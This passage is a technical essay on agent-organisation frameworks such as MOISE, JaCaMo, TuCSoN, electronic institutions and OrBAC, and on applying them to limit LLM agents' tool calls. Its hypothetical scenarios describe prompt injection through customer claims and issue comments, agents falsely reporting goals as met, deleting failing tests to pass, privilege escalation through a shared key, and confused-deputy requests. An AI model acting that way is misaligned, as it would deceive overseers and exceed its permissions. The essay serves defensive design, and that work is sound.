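A MOISE scheme sets the order of steps, so the shop can have one agent check a claim before another pays it. This seems to be one of MOISE's best protections, though its strength depends on how the platform determines that a goal has been achieved.

The artifact relies on the agent to report that a goal is satisfied. In S-Moise+, the agent reported this to the OrgManager, and the only precondition that Hübner and colleagues list is that the agent had committed to a mission with that goal. The 2013 program also requires all earlier goals to be satisfied. Neither version checks whether the report is true. The artifact doesn't read the order records, so it can't distinguish a correct report from a false one.

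A false report opens the next step and can also oblige another agent to carry it out. Another generic norm, *ngoal*, obliges an agent to achieve each goal of its missions once that goal is open, provided the scheme has the agents it needs. Suppose a hidden instruction in a customer's claim causes the checking agent to report a match that doesn't exist. If the refund agent has already committed to its mission, it is now obliged to pay by a deadline. The platform can't detect any violation. An honest mistake, such as misreading an order number, would have the same result.

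The paper-writing example in the documentation of Moise shows that the platform can record a goal as satisfied when nobody has done the work. Bob's plan for the title waits half a second and prints "writing title...". Alice and Carol each print a line when they should be writing the sections. When the organisation's record shows the goal of a finished paper as satisfied, Bob closes the scheme and starts on a second paper, although nobody has written any of the first. That's reasonable in a demonstration of coordination, but the platform would treat a real team the same way.

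Version 0.10 changed the default type of goal from "achievement" to "performance". An agent fulfils an achievement goal when the organisation records the goal as satisfied, and a performance goal when the organisation records that this agent has done its part. The new default is a more modest description of the information the platform has, but the record is still not evidence that the work was done properly.

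A designer can reduce the risk by raising a goal's cardinality, the number of agents that must achieve it before it counts as satisfied. With a cardinality of two, one mistaken checker could not release a refund. This is another use of separation of duty, and it has the same weakness when both checkers run on the same model and read the same claim. It may be safer to give the check to ordinary code that looks up the order number and reports the result. MOISE allows this because the specification doesn't depend on what kind of program holds a role.

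### JaCaMo's three layers

Most developers now get Moise as part of JaCaMo. The JaCaMo project describes its platform as a combination of Jason for the agents, CArtAgO for the environment and Moise for the organisation. Jason is a language for programming agents with beliefs, goals and plans. CArtAgO provides workspaces, which agents can join, and the artifacts in them.

Lecture slides from Mines Saint-Étienne use a bakery to show how these fit together. The agents share a workspace containing artifacts such as a whiteboard, a clock, an archive and a task scheduler. Their organisation has one group for the cake and another for the schedule. The organisation's own records are also artifacts, which Jason agents use "as any other artifact" (Moise documentation).

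Suppose the shop runs on JaCaMo, and a programmer has wrapped the payment provider in an artifact with an operation called *refund*. When the refund agent takes on a complaint, it calls "commit to mission" on the scheme artifact, which contains an NPL interpreter, so mission_permission applies. When the agent pays, it calls *refund* on the payment artifact. This is an ordinary artifact without an interpreter, so the refund escapes the rules and the artifact does whatever its programmer wrote.

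The agent could also call *refund* without committing to any mission, and no norm would fail. As with the back who picks up the ball, the specification has no way to describe the action.

The design still has an advantage over S-Moise+. An artifact operation is much closer to a tool call than a mission is, because the operation has a name and arguments, acts on one object and runs outside the agent. If the payment artifact made its own check before paying, nothing a confused agent said could bypass that check. Hübner and colleagues mention in 2010 that artifacts make it possible to regiment "physical actions", citing earlier work by Michele Piunti and others, but they don't develop the idea. Controlling an LLM agent's tools through a MOISE organisation would mean building the connection between the organisation and the artifacts that run the tools.

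### A second set of roles in CArtAgO

In 2011, CArtAgO's developers Alessandro Ricci, Michele Piunti and Mirko Viroli described their own form of role-based access control (RBAC) for workspaces. Each workspace has its own roles, policies on which artifact operations each role may use, and a security-registry artifact for managing them. *An RBAC Approach for Securing Access Control in a MAS Coordination Infrastructure* (2004) had already applied RBAC to TuCSoN, another system for coordinating agents.

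CArtAgO's roles are the kind of permissions that security requires. A policy could let the refund clerk, but not the mail clerk, use *refund* on the payment artifact. Moise provides the duties and order of steps that these roles lack. Together, the two systems would cover most of what the shop needs.

But Moise roles and CArtAgO roles share little more than the name. The NOPL program that Hübner generates from a Moise organisation contains no facts about workspaces, artifact operations or CArtAgO roles. JaCaMo 1.0 uses Moise 1.0 with CArtAgO 3.0, but Moise's release notes from version 0.9 to version 1.0 contain no mention of a connection between the two kinds of role. Adopting the refund clerk role in Moise would therefore not, by itself, give an agent the CArtAgO role of the same name.

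A designer could keep the two sets of roles consistent by hand or write an agent to do it, but either way there would be two lists to maintain. If an agent left its Moise role and nobody updated the workspace, it would keep its access to the payments. Ferraiolo and colleagues wanted their dynamic constraints to prevent permissions from outlasting the job in this way. JaCaMo's components are separate packages that change independently, so anyone who plans to rely on the 2011 design should also test that the installed version of CArtAgO still applies its policies.

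### Linking events to norms

Situated artificial institutions, which Hübner's 2015 slides credit to Brito, address the gap with constitutive rules. The designer writes these rules to define what an event or an agent in the environment "counts as" in the institution, and the norms then refer to those institutional facts.

In the slides' example, the mayor is obliged to command an evacuation when an area is at risk. That norm doesn't refer to any particular program or device. Separate constitutive rules determine who or what in the environment counts as the mayor, and which event counts as commanding an evacuation. The designer can therefore replace the equipment and change only the constitutive rules.

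In the shop, such rules could reduce the dependence on agents' reports. A matching entry in the order database could count as "the claim matches an order", and the payment provider's confirmation could count as "the customer has the money back". The checking agent's report alone would then no longer open the refund step. A refund without an open complaint could count as a violation, even if the agent never reported the refund to the organisation.

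The protection would cover only events that the system can observe. If the shop could also pay customers another way, such as with gift vouchers, and nobody wrote a rule for it, the institution would not detect those payments. A counts-as rule also interprets an event after it has happened, so it could expose an unauthorised refund within seconds, but stopping one would still require a check inside the payment artifact. In 2015, Hübner listed several open issues, including how to integrate constitutive rules with normative programs, how to collect all the data needed for monitoring, and how to process so much of it in time.

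## How did other agent-oriented frameworks tie roles to actions?

Several other frameworks also described agent organisations, and some came closer to access control than MOISE did. The frameworks differ mainly in what a role's permission covers and in whether and where software checks it.

### Gaia: access rights on paper

Gaia, a method for designing agent systems that dates from around 2000, makes access rights part of the definition of a role. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, describe each role in a form called a role schema. It lists the role's responsibilities, the protocols it follows with other roles, and its permissions, which are rights to read, change or generate named pieces of information. Their example is CoffeeFiller, a role that keeps an office coffee pot full. Its permissions are:

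```
reads     coffeeMaker     // name of the machine
          coffeeStatus    // full or empty
changes   coffeeStock     // stock level of coffee
```

Its responsibilities are to fill the pot, tell the workers, check the stock, wait until the pot is empty and start again, without ever running out of coffee.

Unlike a MOISE mission, a permission in Gaia specifies a resource and what the role may do with it. Gaia's permissions also suit least privilege, because a role has them only to carry out the responsibilities listed with them. If the online shop's refund clerk had the right to read the whole customer list, a reviewer could ask which responsibility required it.

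The permissions cover only information. Wooldridge and colleagues note that a human role may come with a budget, but they leave such resources to a richer model. Their closest equivalent to a resource permission is a safety responsibility, such as never spending more than the agent's allocation, which the agent must enforce itself.

Gaia does not check permissions while the system runs. Its roles are tools for analysis and need not exist in the finished program. The designer later groups them into agent types, so an agent that combines the mail clerk and refund clerk roles has the rights of both. Wooldridge and colleagues had little reason to add a check, because they did not intend the method for systems whose agents might truly conflict.

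*Developing multiagent systems* (Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2003) extended Gaia to open systems and added rules for the whole organisation. *Gaia Organizational Rules Example*, a page from an online guide, gives the rule that nobody may take the role of setting a conference programme until somebody has played the role of collecting the reviews. Other rules make a role execute one protocol before another, so the shop could require a check before a refund. These rules are still part of a design document.

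Wooldridge and colleagues tried the original method on a real system for managing business processes, and the 2003 article adds two case studies. These applications are evidence that Gaia can describe different kinds of system, but they don't test whether agents stay within their permissions.

### AGR: limits on who can talk to whom

AGR (Agent/Group/Role) is a much smaller model. Abbas and colleagues class it with MOISE+ as a model that developers program into the agents or into middleware. Its main restriction, described in *Agent/Group/Roles* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003), is that two agents may communicate if and only if they belong to the same group. An agent must request each role it wants, and a role exists only within its group. Outsiders cannot see how a group is organised.

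If the shop puts its mail agent and refund agent in separate groups, the mail agent cannot message the refund agent. Another agent must then belong to both groups to pass on genuine claims. But all members of a group may interact freely, so AGR is less selective than a MOISE communication link, which connects particular roles.

Ferber and colleagues describe roles as carrying obligations, authorisations and responsibilities, but their model has no norms to express them. It has only two constraints between roles. Under a correspondence constraint, an agent that takes one role automatically takes another, so it could gain rights that nobody reviewed. Under a dependency constraint, an agent must hold one role to play another.

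An agent also needs authorisation to enter most groups, but an outsider cannot send a request to agents that belong only to the group it wants to join. A gatekeeper that also belongs to an open group could receive such requests. Ferber and colleagues present AGR as a concise model for building simulations and illustrate it with diagrams and a simple example. These do not show whether AGR is secure.

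### Electronic institutions: a governor for every agent

Electronic institutions place a check between each agent and all the others. In *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005), an institution defines what agents may and may not do, and under what circumstances. The designer specifies the institution in the graphical language ISLANDER, and the middleware AMELI runs it. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) emphasise that the middleware can run any institution specification, so developers don't have to write new enforcement software for each application.

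AMELI attaches a governor to each agent, and all the agent's messages to the institution go through it. The governor keeps a copy of the institution's current state, checks each message against the rules and passes on only valid ones. An institution consists of scenes, which are conversations with their own protocols. In a scene for refund claims, the mail agent could present a claim, a records agent could confirm it, and only then could anyone instruct the refund agent to pay. If a hidden instruction led the mail agent to tell the refund agent to pay before the claim was confirmed, the mail agent's governor would block the message.

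If the agent has no other network connection, this is a stronger check than MOISE's OrgBox, which an agent could skip. ISLANDER can also express obligations, such as requiring an agent that wins an auction to pay later.

The permission covers a message at a particular point in a conversation. A governor can reject a claim that arrives at the wrong time, but it will pass a false claim in the right form. It also won't detect a direct call from the refund agent to the payment provider. To catch that call, the shop would have to represent the provider as another agent in the institution, and doing this for every database and file would make the system slow and cumbersome. Developers have built working systems with these tools, so the approach is practical, but those systems are little evidence of how it would cope with a confused or hostile agent.

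### TuCSoN: a private interface to the organisation

TuCSoN comes closest to providing the control the shop needs. Its agents cooperate by leaving records, called tuples, in shared stores. An agent can add a tuple (*out*), read one that matches a pattern (*rd*), or read and remove one (*in*). In *Engineering Trust in Complex System through Mediating Infrastructures*, Ricci and Omicini call the stores tuple centres and explain that developers can program how the stores react to each operation. Because agents use the same few operations to send messages and to use resources, one check can cover both.

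An agent coordination context (ACC) checks whether an agent's roles allow an action. *An Organisation Infrastructure for Multi-Agent Systems based on Agent Coordination Contexts* (Viroli, Ricci and Omicini, 2005) calls it "a sort of private interface" between an agent and its environment. *An algebraic approach for modelling organisation, roles and contexts in MAS* (Omicini, Ricci and Viroli, 2005) compares it to a control room. The agent can perceive the organisation only through the room's screens and lights and can act only through its buttons, and the room has no buttons for actions the agent's roles don't allow.

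An agent obtains and uses an ACC in four steps:

1. It asks the infrastructure for an ACC and names the roles it wants.
2. The infrastructure checks its identity and whether it may hold those roles together.
3. If the request is acceptable, the infrastructure puts the policies of those roles into an ACC and releases it to the agent.
4. The agent makes every later request through the ACC, which admits only the actions that a policy allows at that moment.

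Ricci, Viroli and Omicini (2004), in *Agent Coordination Context*, write the policies as rules in the logic programming language Prolog:

```
can_do(CurrentState, Action, NextState) :- Conditions.
```

In one example, students may print only plain text, while professors may print any type of document and read the printer's settings. Technicians may read and change the settings, but no rule lets them print. In another example, users may leave a message for anyone in a shared message box but may collect only messages addressed to them. These rules depend on the contents of a request as well as the name of the operation.

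Permissions can also depend on what has already happened. Ricci and colleagues show this with the contract net, a protocol in which a master announces a task, collects bids and awards the task to a bidder. The ACC lets the master award the task only after it has collected the bids, and only to one of those bidders.

The shop could give its refund agent a similar policy. Suppose the tuple centre *refundable* holds one record for each paid order, and another program makes the payments listed in *payments*:

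```
can_do(init, claims ? in(claim(Order, Amount)),
       claimed(Order, Amount)).
can_do(claimed(Order, Amount), refundable ? in(order(Order, Amount)),
       matched(Order, Amount)).
can_do(claimed(Order, _), claims ? out(rejected(Order)), init).
can_do(matched(Order, Amount), payments ? out(refund(Order, Amount)), init).
```

The agent takes a claim and looks for an order with the same number and amount. If it finds one, it may refund exactly that amount on that order; otherwise it can only reject the claim. An email from someone who never bought anything cannot produce a refund, however persuasive it is, because the agent never reaches the state that allows one. A second claim on the same order also fails, because the first removed the record.

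In MOISE, the agent could simply report that the order matched, whereas here the match depends on the result of an operation. But the policy cannot check whether the customer's kettle is broken, and anyone who can write to *refundable* can enable new refunds.

An ACC records only its own agent's history, so a rule that one agent must check a claim before another pays it belongs in a tuple centre, which both agents use. Ricci and colleagues give an example in which a tuple centre releases task C after receiving reports that tasks A and B succeeded. This is similar to a MOISE scheme and is equally vulnerable to false reports.

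### RBAC-MAS: protocols in place of permissions

Omicini and colleagues turned this design into RBAC-MAS, a formal version of role-based access control (RBAC) for multi-agent systems. In place of a list of permissions, a role has policies, which are protocols made up of actions. They combine actions with three operators:

- a ; b allows a and then b.
- a + b allows a choice between a and b.
- a ‖ b allows both, in any order.

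A policy can also refer to itself, so D := (a + b) ; D allows a and b any number of times, as an ordinary list of permissions would. The policy *refund* ‖ *refund* ‖ *refund* allows at most three refunds, which would limit the damage from a deceived agent even if every other check failed.

An agent enters the organisation with an empty ACC and activates its roles one at a time. A separation-of-duty rule prevents an agent from activating a particular role while it has every role in a specified set active. Such a rule can stop an agent from combining three roles while still allowing any two of them, which MOISE cannot do. But the rules only cover roles that are active at the same time, so an agent could request a refund in one role, drop that role and then approve the refund in another, unless the designer also restricts the order in which agents may activate roles.

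Withdrawing rights is harder. In the formal rules, activating a role copies its policies into the agent's ACC, and the copy stays the same if the organisation later changes a policy's definition. Dropping a role is also an action the agent takes. The shop's owner could therefore tighten the refund policy while a compromised agent kept working under the old one.

Omicini and colleagues let a policy include two continuations after the same action, one that ends and one that repeats, and the infrastructure selects between them. The owner could then stop the agent after its current refund, but only if the designer had already written that choice into the policy.

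The documented software offers much less control than the formal model. According to Stefano Mariani's developer guide to TuCSoN, a permission is currently just the name of an operation. A mail clerk permitted to use *out* for claims would also pass this permission check when using it for payments. The shop's four rules depend on distinctions that these permissions cannot express.

TuCSoN also helps apply least privilege. An agent can list the permissions it wants, and TuCSoN gives it the role with the fewest permissions that includes them all. If no role qualifies, the agent gets no ACC. This helps an honest agent avoid excess rights, but an injected instruction could lead an agent to ask for more, up to the limits of the roles open to it. The default role allows nothing if the owner has installed RBAC and everything if not.

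The evidence for ACCs is mainly formal definitions and small examples. In 2004, Ricci and colleagues listed tests on real applications, such as workflow systems, as future work.

### SODA: access to a university building

Four years later, *RBAC-MAS & SODA*, by Molesini, Denti and Omicini, used RBAC-MAS to plan access to a university building. It used SODA, a method for designing agent systems, to separate the devices and records that control the doors from the rules about who may enter. The university could then change a rule without redesigning the rest of the system.

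The design has seven roles. A student may enter an office only with an appointment and while the person they are visiting is there. A visitor must have a guide, and the guide may not take another role in the same session because that would leave the visitors alone. The system administrator may change the rules for the building but not for the offices, while a professor may change the rules for their own office. Similarly, the shop could let one agent manage the rules for mail but not those for refunds.

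Molesini and colleagues argue that the environment, rather than the agents, should enforce access rules, but their design only partly achieves this. A device at the door generates an event when someone enters, and an agent called the Access Manager then consults the artifact that stores the access rights. Unless the door stays locked until the Access Manager responds, the system will detect an intruder without keeping them out. The decision also passes through an agent, so an LLM in that position could become a confused deputy.

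The rules are written in English, and Molesini and colleagues left a formal language for them to future work. Their study is a design exercise with no measurements, so it is evidence that RBAC-MAS can express realistic requirements, but not that the resulting system would be secure.

### OrBAC: norms about actions

Security researchers approached the same problem by adding organisations and norms to access control. *Organization Based Access Control* (Abou El Kalam and colleagues, 2003) introduced the OrBAC model, with health care as its main example. Hospitals may want the same kind of rule but have different staff, software and records, so OrBAC separates the general rule from the details of each system.

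It does this by grouping the three parts of a request. Subjects, meaning users or programs, have roles. Actions with the same purpose form an activity, and objects with something in common form a view. A rule also has a context, which is a condition that must hold. The model derives a concrete permission as follows:

```
Permission(org, role, activity, view, context)
  ∧ Empower(org, subject, role)
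  ∧ Consider(org, action, activity)
  ∧ Use(org, object, view)
  ∧ Define(org, subject, action, object, context)
  ⇒ Is_permitted(subject, action, object)
```

In the shop, refund clerks could have permission to perform the activity "repay" on the view "paid orders" in the context "the customer has an open complaint". *Empower* gives the refund agent its role, *Consider* classifies the payment provider's *refund* function as a way to repay, and *Use* places order 1182 among the paid orders. If *Define* establishes that the complaint is open, the agent may refund that order, but this permission ends when the complaint closes.

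The shop could switch payment providers without rewriting the rule if it classified the new function under "repay". If nobody classifies a new tool, no permission covers it, which is a fail-safe default, but no prohibition covers it either.

OrBAC expresses prohibitions and obligations in the same terms as permissions, so the shop could oblige a records clerk to check each new claim. If a permission and a prohibition apply to the same request, the designer needs a way to decide which takes priority.

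Like a MOISE goal, an OrBAC context can be recorded wrongly if it depends on an agent's word. OrBAC is a model for writing policies, so other software has to intercept each request and check whether the policy permits it. The hospital examples show what the rules can express but don't test them with autonomous agents.

### How the frameworks compare

None of these frameworks meets all of the shop's needs. RBAC-MAS can check each action in sequence but cannot oblige an agent to act. OrBAC has both action-level permissions and obligations but no mediation point of its own. MOISE has the most developed plan for shared work but doesn't control the actions that carry it out.

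| Framework | What a permission covers | Default when no rule applies | Mediation point | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOISE | Committing to a mission | Missions are closed; other actions are open | The organisation's own records, for organisational operations only | Yes, and each one implies a permission |
| Gaia | Reading, changing or generating information | The design grants no right | None at run time | Responsibilities, in the design only |
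| AGR | Contact with members of the same group | No contact between groups; free contact within them | Entry to a group | None in the formal model |
| Electronic institutions | Sending a message at a given point in a protocol | The message is blocked | Each agent's governor | Yes |
| RBAC-MAS with ACCs | An action, including its arguments and its place in a sequence | The action is blocked | Each agent's ACC | None |
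| SODA building design | An action in a particular space | Denial, as a design principle | Artifacts that manager agents consult | None |
| OrBAC | An activity on a view in a context | No permission follows | Left to other software | Yes |

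## How could a MOISE organisation control the tool calls of LLM agents?

MOISE records which agent has taken on which work and which steps are open, but it does not cover tools. To control LLM agents with it, a designer would have to add a grant, which links a goal to the tool calls an agent needs to achieve it. The grant, the rule that applies it and the example software team below are new and not part of MOISE or JaCaMo. No experiment has tested them.

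The nearest precedent comes from reinforcement learning. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links MOISE+ roles and missions to "constraint guides". The designer supplies the logic of these guides, and the framework applies it during training. LLM agents usually use models that are already trained, so their constraints have to apply to each tool call instead.

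### The grant and the decision rule

A grant names a goal, a tool and a condition on the tool's arguments. In a team that fixes bugs, a grant for the goal "write the fix" could cover the tool *write_branch*, provided the branch is the one set aside for that bug. Grants are attached to goals so that an agent has a tool only while it is working on the goal. If they were attached to roles, the agent would keep the tool between jobs.

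A tool call passes only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent plays a role in a group responsible for the scheme.
2. The specification permits or obliges that role to take on a mission.
3. The agent has committed to that mission in this scheme.
4. One of the mission's goals is enabled, meaning that the team has achieved every earlier goal but not yet this one.
5. The grant for that goal covers the tool and its arguments.

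In the style of the programs that Hübner generates from a MOISE specification, the rule looks like this:

```
may_call(Agent, Tool, Args) :-
    fplay(Agent, Role, Group) &
    responsible(Group, Scheme) &
    mission_role(Mission, Role) &
    committed(Agent, Mission, Scheme) &
    mission_goal(Mission, Goal) &
    enabled(Goal, Scheme) &
    grant(Goal, Scheme, Tool, Args).
```

Moise already records the information needed to check every line except the last. The variable *Scheme* must refer to the same running scheme wherever it appears, or an agent assigned to one bug could use a goal that is open for another bug.

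The first two conditions repeat a test that the norm *mission_permission* applies when the agent commits to a mission. Repeating it is useful because Hübner's 2013 program lets an agent leave its role while still committed to a mission. Since this rule checks the role again at every call, an owner who removes a compromised agent from its role also removes its tools, even if the agent is still committed to the mission.

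The checking software should refuse any call for which *may_call* is not true. It should not rely on a norm that ends in *fail*, because somebody could delete that norm by accident.

Sub-roles now inherit grants along with missions, so a careless permission for *soc* would give tools to the whole team. Grants on the root goal carry a similar risk because many missions include it. Designers would do better to attach grants only to goals at the bottom of the goal tree.

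### Four agents and twelve tools

Suppose a team has four LLM agents: a triager, a coder, a reviewer and a deployer. A customer has opened issue 311, which reports that the checkout page charges for delivery twice. Someone on the staff starts a scheme for that issue, with four goals in sequence:

| Goal | Role | Tools granted | Condition on the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage the issue | Triager | read_issue, comment_issue, read_repo | Issue 311; the checkout repository |
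| Write the fix | Coder | read_issue, read_repo, write_branch, run_tests | Issue 311; the branch fix-311 |
| Review the fix | Reviewer | read_diff, read_repo, run_tests, approve_change | The version of fix-311 that passed the tests; the reviewer did not write it |
| Release the fix | Deployer | merge_change, read_secret, deploy_staging, deploy_production, rollback | The approved version; the deployment key |

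If all four agents share all 12 tools, there are 48 agent–tool pairs. Giving each role its own tools cuts these to 16 (3 + 4 + 4 + 5). While only "write the fix" is enabled, 4 remain, all belonging to the coder.

Now suppose the coder calls *write_branch* to change a file on fix-311. The agent plays the coder role in the group responsible for this scheme, the role has permission for the coding mission, and the agent has committed to that mission. "Write the fix" is enabled and its grant covers writing to fix-311, so the call passes.

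While reading the issue, the coder finds a stranger's comment with a hidden instruction to deploy the branch to production so that the maintainers can see the bug. The coder calls *deploy_production*. The first four conditions hold as before, but no grant for "write the fix" covers that tool, so the call fails. An attempt to write directly to the main branch would also fail, but because of its arguments.

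The reviewer's grant prevents agents from approving their own code more reliably than role compatibility did. A chain of compatible roles may still let one agent be both coder and reviewer, but the grant's condition on who wrote the change stops that agent from approving its own work.

The number of pairs is only a rough measure of safety. It counts *read_issue* the same as *deploy_production*, and it doesn't reflect the danger of *run_tests*, which executes whatever code the coder has just written. If the tests run on a machine with network access and stored passwords, a deceived coder can write a "test" that deploys to production without calling *deploy_production*. The test machine therefore needs to be isolated and hold no useful credentials.

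A permission tied to a goal can also expire too early. The deployer needs *rollback* most when a release has gone live and something breaks, but if the goal counts as achieved when the release goes live, the deployer loses *rollback* at that moment. The designer could add a later goal, such as "production has run without errors for an hour", and grant *rollback* until that goal is achieved.

The rule also can't check the content of a permitted call. If the stranger's comment persuades the coder to put a back door in the checkout code, the rule still allows the call, because the coder is writing to the right branch at the right time. The team then depends on its tests and its reviewer to find the back door.

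### Roles that limit arguments

Most of the protection in this example comes from the conditions on arguments. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a working system with limits of this kind. They work at Microsoft, and their system controls more than 20 LLM agents that help run a cloud provider's network. It checks each tool call at five levels:

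| Level | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Platform | The caller must belong to a particular security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the service that describes the network's layout, but not the one that reaches devices |
| Function | It may look up a device but not change its configuration |
| Parameter | The name of the environment must not match a pattern for production |
| Execution context | The call must come during an active incident and affect at most 10 devices |

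A refusal at any level stops the call. Each tool's team writes the roles for it in a text file, and a second reviewer has to approve any change. Other teams can combine these roles into their own. In one example, a network operations role is allowed to query the layout service only for data centres whose names start with dc1, dc2 or dc3.

Malik and colleagues found that permission to call a function was too broad by itself, because an agent allowed to query any device could map the whole network. They also found that agents regularly tried to call tools outside their declared scope because the model had hallucinated abilities. This can happen without an attacker, which is a practical reason to refuse calls by default.

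Their examples use two kinds of pattern. One permits only three listed data centres, and the other prohibits environments whose names start with "prod-". The list of permissions is much safer, because the prohibition would let an agent change a new production environment named "live-europe". Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults guards against this mistake. Malik and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which is that text patterns cannot express every condition on what a value means.

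Their system has roles but no missions or goals. The closest equivalent is its execution context, which allows certain tool calls only while an incident is active. A MOISE scheme could make this context more detailed by allowing a different set of calls at each step of the work.

### What the rule depends on

The software that checks the rule needs accurate facts, starting with which agent is making the call. Each agent needs its own credential, and the program that runs the agent should attach it to every call, outside the text that the model reads and writes. If all four agents share one key, the coder can obtain the deployer's rights by giving the deployer's name. Malik and colleagues give each agent service its own identity to prevent this and to trace each action to one agent.

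Agents should not hold any credential that a tool accepts directly, because they could then call the tool without passing the check. The software team above breaks this rule. When the deployer calls *read_secret*, the deployment key enters the model's input, where an injected instruction could make the agent leak it or use it elsewhere. It would be safer for the checking software to add the key to approved deployment calls and for no agent to have *read_secret*. This would cut the 16 pairs to 15 by removing one of the most dangerous.

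The check must run outside the model. JaCaMo's artifacts, which Boissier and colleagues describe as a way to model any kind of resource or tool, are a natural place for it. A programmer could wrap each tool in an artifact that checks the organisation's records before calling the real tool.

LLM agents can already use tools in this form. In *S-ORA*, Tonelli, Ricci and Ciortea model tools as artifacts with their own state, so an agent can start a long operation and do other work while it runs. Their agents also read tool manuals that include safety constraints, and followed these manuals to manage a simulated nuclear reactor. A manual helps a well-meaning agent use a tool properly, but it is still text in the model's input, so the constraints that matter most for security would also have to be in the artifact's code.

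The decision rule does not cover what happens when an agent loses its role during a long operation. For example, a deployment may take ten minutes, and the deployer might lose its role after five. The designer has to choose whether the artifact cancels the operation or lets it finish. Cancelling could leave the deployment half done, which may be worse than finishing it or never starting it.

Finally, the environment must determine when a goal has been achieved, because JaCaMo would otherwise accept the agent's own report. In the software team, "write the fix" should close only when the test system reports that a particular version of the branch has passed. Closing the goal also ends the coder's write access, so the coder cannot change the code while the reviewer is reading it.

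An agent may be able to tamper even with this evidence about its own work. Tests are often stored in the same repository as the code, and a coder that can edit them can make the test run pass by deleting the tests that fail. The grant for *write_branch* should exclude the test files, or the test system should take its tests from the main branch.

Other goals are harder to verify. The code-hosting service can confirm that the reviewer approved a change, but not that the change deserved approval. Nothing in the environment can confirm that the triager judged the issue correctly. If the reviewer rejects the fix, somebody has to reopen the "write the fix" goal, which gives the coder its write access back. Only a person, or simple code that doesn't read strangers' text, should be able to reopen goals, start a scheme or set its issue number.

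### When one agent asks another to act

After its deployment call fails, the coder might ask the deployer to deploy fix-311. The team needs a policy on whose rights apply to such a request.

If the deployer acts with its own rights, it may become a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler did. The coder could then trigger any action that the deployer can perform.

If the deployer acts with the coder's rights, the deployment fails, as it should. But letting an agent act with the requester's rights is dangerous when a powerful agent asks a weaker one for help. If the deployer asks the triager to summarise an issue, the triager reads strangers' comments while holding the right to deploy to production.

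A third policy gives the agent only the rights that both agents have, which is the intersection of their rights. This prevents escalation in both directions, but the software team shows what it costs:

| Agents | Tools that both roles have |
|---|---|
| Triager and coder | read_issue, read_repo |
| Triager and reviewer | read_repo |
| Coder and reviewer | read_repo, run_tests |
| Deployer and any other agent | None |

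No other agent could ask the deployer to do anything. The better a designer separates the roles, the less the agents can do for each other under this policy.

Malik and colleagues avoid the problem by intersecting different permissions. In their system, an agent's call carries a token from the person it works for, the agent's identity and the execution context, and the call must be within the limits of all three. If a developer who may deploy only to staging starts the work, the deployer agent cannot deploy to production, even if its role allows it. People usually have broader rights than agents, so this intersection is seldom empty.

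However, Malik and colleagues' design requires the person to have an active session, which is awkward for an incident at night. The person's token also doesn't change when the agent reads hostile text. Under the rule that David C relayed, a coder that had read a stranger's comment would drop to the stranger's privileges, but in this design its calls would still carry the developer's authority. Malik and colleagues also say that their policies do not fully resolve how far to trust one agent's output when it becomes another's input.

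They handle risky changes differently. Their agents can't write to network devices, so an agent that has found a remedy passes it to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook runs with its own rights, which are greater than the agent's. This is normally how a confused deputy arises, but a message can't make a playbook perform a step that isn't already in it. A deceived agent could still trigger the wrong playbook, or the right one at the wrong time. Several people must approve the most dangerous operations, and an agent can't start the approval process.

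A MOISE scheme would allow a further option, in which requests between agents carry no authority at all. The deployer may deploy because the review is complete and its own goal is enabled. The coder's message can give the deployer information but cannot add to its rights. If the person's rights also set an upper limit, as in Malik and colleagues' system, the policy is:

allowed calls = rights of the person who started the scheme ∩ grants for the acting agent's enabled goals

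Under this policy, the coder can't get a deployment even if it persuades the deployer, because the goal "release the fix" is not yet enabled. Once that goal is enabled, the deployer can release only the approved version. The coder could still persuade the deployer to roll back a good release, since the grant allows that. Allowing rollbacks only when production is reporting errors would prevent this.

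Some useful requests won't fit the scheme. For example, the coder may want the reviewer to run a test before the review is open. It would be sensible to limit the call to the rights both agents hold, but the checking software would have to know which message led to which call. An LLM reads all its messages together, and nobody can reliably trace a tool call to one of them. The cautious solution is to allow only the rights shared by every agent whose messages are in the model's input, but then an agent loses rights each time a colleague writes to it. It may be simpler to allow such requests only for reading, or to make the extra test a goal in the scheme.

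### Symbolic agents that use LLMs

Several research groups have combined LLMs with older agent languages, mostly by placing the model inside an agent that a developer has programmed. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, write their agents in AgentSpeak, the language on which Jason is based. One plan prompts an LLM to judge whether a task is feasible and to write the code, then saves the result to a file. The plan fixes the agent's actions and has no deployment step, so an injected instruction could corrupt the code but could not make this plan deploy it.

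*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) likewise uses the LLM for language and leaves the decisions to the programmed agent. The LLM can be added to an existing agent without changing the agent's source code. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) adds LLM calls to ASTRA, another agent language, and cites a survey that found little work on connecting LLMs to toolkits of this kind.

These designs limit an agent's actions without any organisation, but they give up the flexibility that makes LLM agents attractive. The protection weakens as the model makes more of the choices. In NatBDI, which Bădică and colleagues describe, a language model judges whether a plan's written conditions follow from the agent's beliefs. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025) goes further and has a generative model write new plans for AgentSpeak agents. If a generated plan can contain any action available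 to the agent, the team again needs a check on tool calls.

Dam and colleagues also want norms to govern their agents. A norm could forbid a coder to submit code that leaks private data, or oblige a tester to look for such leaks. A component inside each agent would check the agent's goals, plans and actions, and the LLM's output, against the norms. In one of their examples, a coding agent accidentally logs users' internet addresses, and the component then detects and removes them. Here the norm is enforced after the agent has broken it, and enforcement depends on the agent's own software working properly. In 2025 the team had built the core of the agent but had yet to build the system of norms or run the experiments.

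### Roles and organisations for LLM agents

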